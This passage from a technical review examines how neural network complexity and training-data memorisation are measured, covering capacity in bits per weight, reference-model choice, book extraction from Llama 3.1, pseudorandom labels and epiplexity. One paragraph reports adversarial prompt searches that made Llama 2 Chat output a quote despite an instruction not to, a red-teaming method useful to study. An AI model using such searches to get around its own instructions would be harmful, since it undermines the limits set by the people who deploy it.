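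The premise would be right if a physical source of randomness had produced the initial weights. Their complexity would then be close to their full random content, and training with weight decay might erase much of it. But QuBD would give practically the same readings whether the initial weights came from a physical source or a secure generator, since no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. A fall in QuBD is therefore evidence that the rounded weights have become more regular within 4 × 4 windows, or that their values have become less evenly spread, but not that K has fallen. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* that trained weights have more structure than untrained ones, which could well be true for anyone who can't recover the seed.

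### How precisely a network needs its weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with an approach that ignores details of the weights that don't affect the loss. The approach comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a trained network whose loss is at most ε higher than the network's own. As ε shrinks,

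V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, affects only the smaller logarithmic factor. Picking out a region of volume V takes about log 1/V bits, so each halving of the tolerance costs roughly λ more bits.

With two weights and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is w₁², the second weight doesn't affect it, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. In a model with d weights, λ is d/2 if there is no redundancy and smaller if there is.

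Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n independent examples from a source the network can represent exactly, there is a two-part code that exceeds the ideal code length by

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

The code gives shorter codewords to predictors that occupy a larger volume of weight space, much like the earlier code based on random draws of weights. If λ were 500, the leading term for 50,000 training examples would be 7.8 kilobits, whereas the usual formula gave 7.8 megabits for a million weights.

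They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points in training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5, then compared the number of levels at that point with an estimate of λ. Over long stretches of training, the points lay close to a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints. Low-rank approximation gave a similar but looser relationship, which flattened out late in training for the largest model. Networks with a higher λ also tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for all weights. Deleting attention heads, which are components of a transformer, gave results too erratic to compare.

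The close fit is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the estimate of λ and the critical number of levels both tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if they had little else in common. Second, the estimate is also a test of how well the network withstands disturbance, and it is hardly surprising that networks sensitive to noise in their weights are also sensitive to rounding. The estimate is made by running a noisy form of gradient descent around the trained weights and multiplying the average rise in loss by 30. An estimate of 150 thus corresponds to a rise of 5 nats per token, ten times the tolerance in the rounding test.

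The absolute values are not credible either, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates of λ are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. They argue informally, from rounding, that the critical number of bits per weight is about (λ/d) × log 1/ε. For λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance ε of 0.5, this is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. The terms the formula leaves out must account for practically all the bits a real model needs.

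The two methods also show opposite trends for Pythia. The estimated λ mostly rises during training, which means the models need more precise weights as they learn, while QuBD falls. The training periods measured may overlap only in part, since Urdshals and colleagues excluded checkpoints after step 90,000. Both trends can hold even where the periods overlap, because weights can form more regular local patterns and still need more precision. We would also expect a measure of how much a network has learned from its data to rise during training, whether the network has learned rules or memorised examples.

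### Correlation with test accuracy

A measure that reliably followed test accuracy would be useful even if it were unrelated to K, because it could warn of overfitting when no held-out data are available. QuBD's rise in the overfitting run is promising, but the measure would also have to work across different architectures and training methods. The 100 pretrained models would have been a good test of this, but the experimenters didn't compare the models' QuBD ratios with their accuracies.

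A simpler possible explanation for the correlation on Fashion-MNIST is the number of weight updates. All the networks trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images, so those with 100 images received 100 updates and those with 40,000 received about 31,000. More updates give the weights more time to move away from their initial values and weight decay more time to act. Both could make the weights look more regular, regardless of what the network learns. The overfitting run is evidence that updates aren't the whole explanation, because the ratio rose as training continued, but it covered only one architecture and one dataset.

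Training a network on 40,000 shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising them, would separate the two explanations. If the network fitted them in the same number of updates and its QuBD ratio stayed high, the measure would have distinguished memorisation from generalisation in at least this case. If the ratio instead fell as far as it does with true labels, the correlation with accuracy would only reflect how long the networks had trained.

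## Counting the bits that language models memorise

The weights alone don't show which texts a network has stored. Morris and colleagues instead measure how many fewer bits it takes to describe each text with the network's help. This is the most direct attempt so far to measure memorisation with Kolmogorov complexity.

### Savings over a reference model

Let x be a training text and θ the trained network. Total memorisation, K(x) − K(x|θ), is the shared information discussed earlier, which counts rules and memorised details alike. To separate them, Morris and colleagues introduce a reference model ρ, which stands for the true source of the data. Unintended memorisation is what the trained network saves for someone who already has the reference model:

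unintended memorisation = K(x|ρ) − K(x|ρ, θ).

They call the rest of the total "generalisation". Suppose a text consists of an ordinary sentence and a random ten-digit telephone number. Encoding it with a good reference model might take 45 bits for the sentence and 33 for the number, since knowing English doesn't help predict random digits. If encoding it with a trained network takes 45 bits for the sentence and one for the number, the network's unintended memorisation is 32 bits.

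*Paper Review*, a 2025 blog post, applies the Shannon version of these definitions to a small example. A coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with equal chances, and a "network" stores the result of a single toss. Its total memorisation is one bit. Someone who knew the bias would still be missing 0.47 bits about the toss on average, so 0.47 bits count as unintended memorisation and the other 0.53 as generalisation, even though the network has only copied its data. The post calls this odd. But the stored toss correctly predicts the next one 82% of the time, and the definitions concern what the stored information is about, not how it was stored.

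### Likelihoods in place of K

Since K is uncomputable, Morris and colleagues replace K(x|θ) with the code length log 1/p_θ(x), and K(x|ρ) with log 1/p_ρ(x). For the joint term K(x|ρ, θ) they use whichever model gives the text the higher probability. A program with access to both models could do the same, at the cost of one more bit to say which it used. The measure becomes

unintended memorisation ≈ the larger of 0 and log [p_θ(x) / p_ρ(x)].

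For ordinary text there is no good estimate of K(x), so this is the only part of memorisation they can measure there.

Choosing one model for the whole text can hide a memorised passage. Suppose the reference model needs 3 bits for each of 64 tokens, or 192 bits. The trained network is small and needs 6 bits per token for the first half, but it has memorised the second half and needs only 0.5 bits per token there. Its total is 208 bits, so its unintended memorisation is zero. A code that switched from the reference model to the trained network halfway would take 118 bits, including 6 to specify where to switch, 74 fewer than the reference model alone.

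The rule can also give a positive value when nothing has been memorised, because it never gives a negative one. If two equally good models have code lengths for a text neither has seen that differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 bits, the rule gives an average of 4 bits per text, or 4 megabits for a million such texts. An experimenter can measure this error by scoring unseen texts in the same way, and then subtract it.

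### Random strings and 3.6 bits per weight

To measure how much a network can store, Morris and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from. They drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so the reference model is the uniform code, and every bit a network saves relative to that code is memorised. As they enlarged the training set, the total saving rose and then levelled off at a value they take as the network's capacity.

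The estimated capacity is about 3.6 bits per weight. The study covered hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, but the capacity measurements come from models with up to about 20 million. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision held no training data.

A figure caption in an earlier version of the paper gives a capacity of "23.9 MB" for a network with 6.86 million weights. The unit must be megabits, or 3.5 bits per weight, because megabytes would mean 27.9 bits per weight, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. Each training sequence contains 704 bits, so the network could store about 34,000 sequences in full. If it trained on 100,000 sequences, which contain 70.4 megabits, encoding them with the network's help would still take 46.5 megabits, or 465 bits per sequence.

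By the definition that uses K, however, the network has memorised almost nothing. A pseudorandom generator produced the random tokens, so a program of perhaps 5,000 bits can print the whole training set, as with the 128-bit seed at the start. Total memorisation cannot exceed K(x), which is at most about the length of that program, but the reported 23.9 megabits is nearly 5,000 times that length.

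Training cannot find the seed used to generate the tokens, so truly random tokens, for which K(x) is about 704 bits per sequence, would almost certainly have given the same plateau. The estimate therefore holds for random data. However, because training cannot find the seed, the experiment measures information for an observer with limited computing time, and the likelihoods do not approximate the K in the definitions.

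### Rival estimates of capacity

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement and got 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all 2.2 million weights of a small language model. To check the measure, they also scored 1,024 unseen random sequences and found less than 0.25 memorised bits in each. But the number of bits per weight rose with training, from 3.04 after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising by a few per cent with each doubling of the steps.

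They mainly studied LoRA adapters, a common type of the small add-on networks mentioned earlier. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, depending on their size and position. In one experiment, an adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the frozen network's outputs were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. After Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, so the earlier measurement, which was based on likelihoods, had missed most of what the adapter could store.

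Other experiments gave lower figures, such as Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per weight for random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit with 100,000 random 100-bit strings. Some strings appeared far more often than others, ranging from about 42 times to about four million in the longer runs. They counted a string as fully memorised once the network predicted 90% of its bits. Stating which 10 of 100 predictions are wrong takes 44 bits, so such a string may account for only 56 bits of storage. On the other hand, they ignored partly learned strings.

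Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks memorise faster with practice. When they replaced all the strings halfway through training, the networks learned the new set much faster than the first, and the largest one-layer network memorised some strings after seeing them once. A capacity measured after a fixed number of steps therefore depends partly on how quickly the network has learned to memorise.

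| Study | What the networks memorised | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 3.5 (16-bit weights) or 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on the small model | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 bits, unequally frequent | 0.5 to 1 |
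| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

All these studies found or assumed that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, and blame the earlier results on short training and poorly chosen settings. They searched extensively for the best settings and trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", for up to 40,000 passes through the data. The width a network needed to learn every fact grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

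Their criticism of short training is fair, as the results of Tan and colleagues confirm. But the logarithmic law leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of trainable numbers for every person, place or relation in the data and grew with the number of facts. By the counting bound, a network cannot store more random bits than its weights contain. If each of the 49,920 facts names one of 1,000 possible objects, the facts carry about 498 kilobits. At a width of 20, the weights outside the table would number 5,100 and contain 163 kilobits at 32 bits each, so the table would have to hold the rest.

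Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem that a transformer can memorise N facts with a number of weights that grows roughly as the square root of N. The counting bound still applies, so a thousand weights can store a million random yes-or-no answers only if each weight holds a thousand bits. At a fixed precision, capacity in bits can't grow faster than the number of weights, although the number of bits stored per weight may be improved.

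According to Basareh and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a network stored about 2 bits per weight when trained on invented biographies with each fact repeated 1,000 times, and 1 bit when each fact was repeated 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the 2-bit estimate and the 3.6-bit estimate of Morris and colleagues to link the number of facts a language model stores to its number of weights. This is risky because a model trained on ordinary text may use little of its capacity for arbitrary facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* argues that the space available for such facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights, since regularisation discourages memorising and structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity. Dividing the information in a model's stored facts by either estimate would then greatly underestimate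 its number of weights.

### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained networks on English text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens and removed duplicates. Their reference model was larger and was trained on much more of the same collection. As the training set grew, unintended memorisation rose until the data roughly filled the network's capacity, and then fell. Test loss was highest near the same point and fell beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network which can no longer store each text separately has to save space by using what the texts have in common.

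The earlier version described this change as the beginning of grokking. The abstract of *How much can language models memorize?*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, omits that description. The omission seems right, because grokking is a delay within one training run, while the paper compares networks trained on different amounts of data.

Part of the fall in unintended memorisation may come from the measure itself. A small network predicts most text less well than a large reference model. Suppose it needs 30 more bits than the reference model to encode a typical unseen text. If it has stored 25 bits about a training text, it still needs 5 more bits than the reference model for that text, so the measure is zero. With a small training set, the network stores enough about each text to make up this difference, but with a large one it doesn't. Morris and colleagues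 acknowledge that their networks end up performing worse on average than the reference model. The improvement in test loss is better evidence that the networks had begun to generalise, because it doesn't depend on a reference model.

They also related capacity to membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a text to infer whether the text was in its training set. Success depended on the ratio of capacity to dataset size and followed an S-shaped curve, from near certainty for small datasets to chance for large ones. They fitted the curve to small networks and used it to predict the results for GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The predictions were good at both ends of the curve and less accurate in the middle, where it is steepest. They conclude that today's language models train on far too much data for loss-based membership inference to work on an average text.

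Tan and colleagues applied the same kind of bit count to adapters that learned three-digit addition. Some learned by imitating correct answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it produces a correct answer. At the same accuracy, the adapters trained by imitation had stored about three times as much information specific to their training examples. When the training data contained random two-digit secrets, these adapters stored 92% of the secret bits. The adapters trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because they rarely or never produced a secret and so received no reward for it.

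### Which reference model?

The amount of unintended memorisation depends on the choice of reference model. Suppose a trained network encodes a text in 60 bits. A small reference model might need 260 bits, which gives 200 bits of unintended memorisation, while a better one might need 180, which gives 120. A third that had trained on the same text might need only 50, which gives zero. All three are reasonable stand-ins for "English". The definition in terms of K has the same problem, because nobody has the true source of English text.

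*Paper Review* requests more justification for the choice of reference model and raises the question of how much the results would change with a different one. It is also unclear what a perfect reference model would be. A famous speech appears on so many web pages that a model of the web ought to predict it word for word. Measured against that model, a network that recites the speech has memorised nothing about its training set by the definition used here, although a copyright lawyer would still call it memorisation.

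*TRAP* (2026) notes that measures of memorisation differ mainly in their reference, which may be a fixed threshold, a compression program, a general-purpose language model, or a model trained without the text in question. Its own measure uses a model trained on the other half of the same data. This avoids the handicap of a small network and, if the two halves share no duplicates, the risk that the reference model has seen the text, but it requires a second training run. Experimenters who can't do a second run could at least report results for several reference models.

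### Texts stored whole

A model that stores few bits per token on average could still have memorised individual texts. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, which could store 252 gigabits at 3.6 bits each. Spread evenly over its roughly 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.017 bits per token, or about one bit for a passage of 64 tokens. If the model needed three bits per token to store a novel of 200,000 tokens, the novel would take up 600 kilobits, about 0.0002% of the model's capacity.

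Morris and colleagues found such exceptions in their own data. When they trained a network on more English text than it could hold, the most memorised sequences tended to contain rare words, often from other languages. Given a single token, the network could reproduce the whole of one sequence that contained a few words of Japanese. They identified these cases by applying their bit count to each text separately, so the problem lies in the averages and in conclusions about the "average text".

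Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much of particular books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book, computed the probability it assigned to the next 50, and repeated this for overlapping passages throughout the book. For comparison, they used a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. A passage counted as memorised only if its probability was higher than that of every passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older works. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10^−21, which corresponds to a code length of 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. The same method found only one memorised passage in another book, *Killer Instinct*.

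The comparison needs no reference model, because it measures how well the same model predicts similar text that was not in its training data. The result depends on how similar the two books are. The method is also conservative, because it sets the threshold at the most predictable passage in the later book and so misses weaker memorisation. The contrast between the novels supports the observation in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that memorisation is not uniform across a model's training data.

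Morris and colleagues doubt that extraction (getting a model to output a training text) is good evidence of memorisation. In their experiments with large datasets, networks completed training texts no more often than unseen ones, so they attribute all the successes to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that texts treated as unseen may have near-duplicates in the training data, and that failing to extract texts with one method doesn't show that other methods would fail. They agree that a comparison with unseen texts is essential. When they gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions needed no memorisation. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Both papers may be right about their own data, because Morris and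 colleagues removed duplicates, while popular books and quotations from them appear many times on the web.

### Prompts shorter than the text

Likelihood reflects only one way of getting a text out of a network. If a network has memorised a poem, a short program can use it to print the poem with every letter shifted one place along the alphabet, but the network will give the shifted version a very low probability. For the shifted version x, K(x|θ) is therefore small but the code length is large. A model trained to refuse requests for a text can likewise give it a low probability while still storing it. In the random-string experiment, the true amount of memorisation could therefore be higher than the estimate, but not lower. On ordinary text the estimate could be too high or too low, because the reference model's code length can also overstate K.

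Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, therefore search for a prompt that makes the model output the text exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it.

A text counts as memorised if the ratio exceeds 1. The search for the shortest prompt starts from five random tokens and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the desired output more likely. It then tries again with one token fewer if it succeeded, or five more if it failed. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so a low ratio is weak evidence that the text isn't stored.

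The search found two meaningless tokens that, when added to a request for a famous quote, made Llama 2 7B Chat produce a well-known saying about imperfection and beauty. When the experimenters instructed the model not to give famous quotes, it refused ordinary requests for them, but another short string still elicited the saying. Methods for making models "unlearn" particular texts also hardly lowered the ratio. This stability gives the ratio an advantage over likelihood. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that rescaling a model's probabilities can change the likelihood of a text without altering the model's most likely output.

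However, the ratio has no reference model, so it can't distinguish memorised text from text that follows a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of "count from 1 to 1000", a prompt of a few tokens that produces a very long output. They set such cases aside because they are interested in creative works.

The ratio also counts tokens, which do not all carry the same amount of information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen prompt token carries up to 15 bits, whereas a good language model might encode ordinary prose in 3 bits per token. Suppose a prompt of 10 tokens elicits a sentence of 30. The ratio is 3, but the prompt takes 150 bits, while encoding the sentence at 3 bits per token takes only 90, so there is no sign that the model has stored anything about the sentence.

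This may be what happened when Cooper and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found that texts written after a model was trained did not compress. They mention that the threshold could be stricter, such as the compression achieved by a language model known not to have seen the text. If the prompt were counted in bits, that threshold would make the ratio another estimate of unintended memorisation, using a prompt instead of the likelihood.

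## Pseudorandom data: short programs that efficient learners cannot find

In the experiments with random strings, a pseudorandom generator supplied the tokens, so the networks stored megabits of data that a program of a few thousand bits could have printed. Nobody can compute K, but this mismatch would remain even if we knew K exactly, because a learner can't use a short program it is unable to find.

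Suppose a cipher labels each image in a dataset with a single bit, which it computes from the image and a secret key of 128 random bits. The same image always gets the same label. Cryptographers call such a function pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function that assigns each image's label by a coin flip, even if the algorithm can look up the label of any image.

With 50,000 training images and 5,000 bits of code for the cipher, K(Y|X) is at most about 5,200 bits, a tenth of the length of the labels. By comparison, the best prequential code for the true CIFAR-10 labels shortened them only to about a fifth of their length. A classifier that contains the cipher and the key also has a program of about 5,200 bits and makes no training errors, so the Occam bound guarantees a test error of at most 7%. These figures suggest that the labels follow a simple rule that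 a network should learn.

However, no efficient learner can do so. Suppose some training procedure produced a network that predicted the cipher's labels for new images with 55% accuracy. We could then test any labelling by using that procedure to train a network on 50,000 of its labels and checking the predictions on 10,000 others. If coin flips had assigned the labels, the accuracy would be 50%, give or take half a percentage point. With the cipher it would be 55%. The test would take no longer than an ordinary training run, so it would efficiently distinguish the cipher from coin flips, and the cipher would not be pseudorandom. The argument applies to every architecture and training method, including those not yet invented.

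A network can still fit the training labels by storing them, but it will guess on new images. As with the random strings, Morris and colleagues' definition of unintended memorisation, taken literally, does not capture this storage. If the reference model includes the cipher, then under the definition the network can have memorised at most about 128 bits, the length of the key.

K(f), the complexity of the network's function, would be a better measure if we knew it. By the Occam bound, a network with no training errors and 50% test error almost certainly has a K(f) above 36 kilobits. Most of those bits must come from the choice of training images, since the cipher and the key account for so few.

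### One-way functions

Pseudorandom generators depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) defines one-wayness for functions f that map λ-bit strings to λ-bit strings. Computing f must take polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. When any polynomial-size algorithm receives f(x) for a random x, its chance of finding an input with that output must fall below 1/λ^c for every constant c as λ grows.

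Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, and a generator into a labelling function like the cipher above. For the converse, *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates a 1990 theorem about universal extrapolation, the task of taking the output of any efficient random process and sampling coin flips that could have produced it. An efficient algorithm can do this, at least for infinitely many input lengths, exactly when one-way functions don't exist. Without one-way functions, a learner could work back from the 50,000 labels to a suitable key and use it to label new images.

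Limiting the running time of the programs doesn't solve this problem because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the generator is fast as well as short. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, is therefore still small. A variant by Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, but this adds only about 30 bits for a program that takes a billion steps. The slow part is searching through 2^128 keys, and neither measure includes the time this takes.

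### Separating structure from noise

An older idea is to split the description of a string into structure and noise. In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed describing a string x by first giving a finite set B that contains it and then its position in a list of that set, which takes log |B| bits. His structure function gives the size of the smallest set available at each level of complexity:

h_x(α) = the smallest log |B| over all sets B that contain x and have K(B) ≤ α.

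Let x be a string of a million bits in which every second bit is 0 and coin flips determine the rest. When α is very small, the best set contains all strings of that length, so h_x(α) is 1,000,000. Once α reaches perhaps 100 bits, it is enough to specify that every second bit is 0, and h_x(α) drops to 500,000. This steep drop represents the string's structure. The curve then falls by one bit for each bit added to α, because each added bit can only fix one more coin flip, which halves the set. This steady decline represents the string's noise and continues until the set contains only x.

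Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the amount of structure as a single number. In the version that Finzi and colleagues use, it is the smallest K(B) over all sets B for which

K(x|B) > log |B| − c.

This condition means that x is a typical member of the set, because nobody who knows B can describe x more than c bits more briefly than by giving its position. The string in the example has a sophistication of about 100 bits. A million zeros and a million coin flips both have less, since the set can contain only x for the zeros and all strings of that length for the coin flips.

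Under sophistication, a pattern can count as noise even if it repeats many times. Suppose a string repeats a pattern of 1,000 coin flips 1,000 times, with occasional errors. The pattern counts as noise because the string is a typical member of the set of noisy repetitions of any 1,000-bit pattern, and that set has a short description. The same would be true of a list of telephone numbers, however often the numbers recurred.

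Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated. A string's sophistication cannot be much higher than its complexity, because the set used to describe it can always be the set that contains only that string. A proof of high sophistication would therefore also prove high complexity, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs beyond a few thousand bits.

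Sophistication also assumes unlimited computing time. In an example from Finzi and colleagues, two mixing fluids produce intricate patterns that a short program could reproduce from suitable random starting conditions. Similarly, given the set of all strings that a pseudorandom generator can print from 128-bit seeds, each string has at most 128 bits of noise, even though it looks like pure noise to every efficient learner.

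A time limit makes sophistication even less useful as a measure of structure. In Koppel's original definition, a program p holds the structure of a string x, its input d holds the noise, and p must halt on every input. Without that requirement, p could always be a fixed interpreter and d the shortest program for x, so no string would count as having much structure. Finzi and colleagues show that if the combined length of p and d only has to match K^t(x), p can be an interpreter with a built-in timeout. This interpreter halts on every input and has constant length, so every string has constant sophistication.

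### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the model's running time and replace the single string with a random variable X, usually a whole dataset drawn from some source. They call their measure epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". A candidate model is a program P that can compute the probability of any possible dataset, and can generate datasets with those probabilities, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

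|P| + the average of log 1/P(X).

Then

epiplexity = |P*|, and time-bounded entropy = the average of log 1/P*(X).

For n coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability. Its length is constant, so the epiplexity is constant, and the time-bounded entropy is about n.

Their main theorem shows that pseudorandom strings give nearly the same values as coin flips. Suppose a generator stretches k random bits into n, and no polynomial-time test accepts its output with probability more than ε above the probability that it accepts n coin flips. Then, for some constant c, the output's time-bounded entropy is between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε.

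The proof uses a counting argument to show that an efficient model P can give code lengths of n − t bits or fewer to at most a fraction 2^−t of all n-bit strings. Checking whether a string has such a short code is an efficient test, so the generator's output passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Summing these probabilities for t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. The uniform model gives a total of n + c bits, so a longer program cannot save enough bits to offset its extra length. For a million bits and an ε of one in a billion, the saving is at most about one bit, even though the Shannon entropy of output from a 128-bit seed is at most 128 bits.

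This result relies on averaging over seeds. X is the output of a seed that nobody has drawn yet, so P* cannot contain the seed. The cipher's 50,000 labels, however, all come from one fixed key. A program that contains this key is short and fast and gives every correct label a probability of 1. If the definition holds the key fixed, the epiplexity of the labels given the images is at most about 5,200 bits and their time-bounded entropy is similarly small, which is the same misleading result as K.

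Finzi and colleagues describe their time limit as covering both training and inference. Their estimators do limit both, but the definition limits only how long a model runs, not how long it takes to find. To get the right answer for the cipher, we have to treat the key as random, which means deciding in advance that the learner doesn't know it. Similarly, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

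Finzi and colleagues also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, though they show only that it grows at least on the order of log n. They consider sources that output random inputs together with labels from a pseudorandom function with a fixed key of m bits. A short model that fitted such sources for many different keys could be used to tell the function from coin flips, which pseudorandomness rules out, so each short model can fit only a tiny fraction of the keys. There are only about 2m programs of log m bits or fewer, too few to cover every key, so at least one key, which the proof does not identify, needs a longer program.

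For a one-terabyte dataset, log n is only 43. The bound is this weak because ordinary one-wayness guarantees only that the fraction of keys falls faster than any power of 1/m. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* assumes a stronger, subexponential form of security for one of its theorems. Under that assumption, the same counting argument would show that epiplexity grows like a power of n.

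### Two estimates from training runs

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and encode the training process instead of the weights. For each computing budget, they choose the network size and the amount of training that give the shortest total description.

Finzi and colleagues' prequential estimate is the difference between upper bounds criticised earlier. It corresponds to the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls almost at once. In most of their experiments, they train for a single pass and measure the final loss on unseen data, so the estimate equals the excess description length.

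Requential coding, the teacher-and-student scheme described earlier, encodes the student directly, so it needs no subtraction. A sampling rule picks the candidate batches so that the accepted ones follow the teacher's probabilities. Each training step then takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, the divergence between the two networks' predictions. According to Qiu and colleagues, the overhead for a divergence of k bits is at most 2 log(1 + k) + 5.21 bits, which is negligible for large batches. If the student gives two possible tokens equal probability and the teacher gives one of them 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Once the student matches the teacher, the divergence is zero, whereas a prequential code still takes 0.47 bits per token to record which one occurred.

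Qiu and colleagues kept the code short by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps and occasionally restarting the teacher from the student. They also found that larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones with the same loss. On datasets of five billion tokens each, students trained on random or repetitive strings had short codes, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. The full prequential code was similar in length for random strings, images and text, because most of it encoded the unpredictable content.

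Finzi and colleagues found that the two estimates, despite the several-fold gap between them, correlate well across the datasets they tested, especially among datasets of the same kind. They warn that this correlation is not guaranteed. Requential coding is also two to ten times slower.

Neither estimate bounds epiplexity itself, because the codes give only an upper bound on the total description length and don't determine how much of it belongs to the model. The definition also allows a program that trains a network while it encodes the data, as in a prequential code. Such a program is little more than the training code, perhaps 50 kilobytes, and its total description length is its own size plus the prequential code length. Apart from those 50 kilobytes, the prequential estimate assigns the same total to a finished network trained on equally many tokens, so it gives no reason to believe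 that the best program is long. Requential coding gives a shorter total, but a better program that learns as it encodes might give an even shorter one.

### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Transformers with up to nine layers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset contained 100 million output tokens for each rule.

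| Rule | Next value of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Makes no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

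All three rules take one line to state, so K(Y|X) is tiny and nearly the same for each, but the networks' results differed greatly. Under rule 15, 48 steps move the whole pattern 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a network can learn to predict some of this behaviour.

The result for rule 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. Finzi and colleagues call its output "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation", but the network receives the initial row, which serves as the seed. From that row, a program can compute the answer exactly in 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. The whole dataset needs about five billion, which an ordinary laptop can do quickly. If the time limit allows this, rule 30 has a time-bounded entropy near zero by the formal definition. The experiment therefore measures what transformers of this size extract when they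 have to predict the final row directly.

Another of their experiments confirms that the choice of models matters. Some networks predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, and others wrote out the row after every fourth step. At small computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter description, and epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows gave the shorter description, probably because they had learned the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. A higher value can therefore mean that the observer lacked the resources to find a simpler explanation. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which applies epiplexity to language models that generate their own training data, states separate budgets for the number of weights and for computing time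 at inference.

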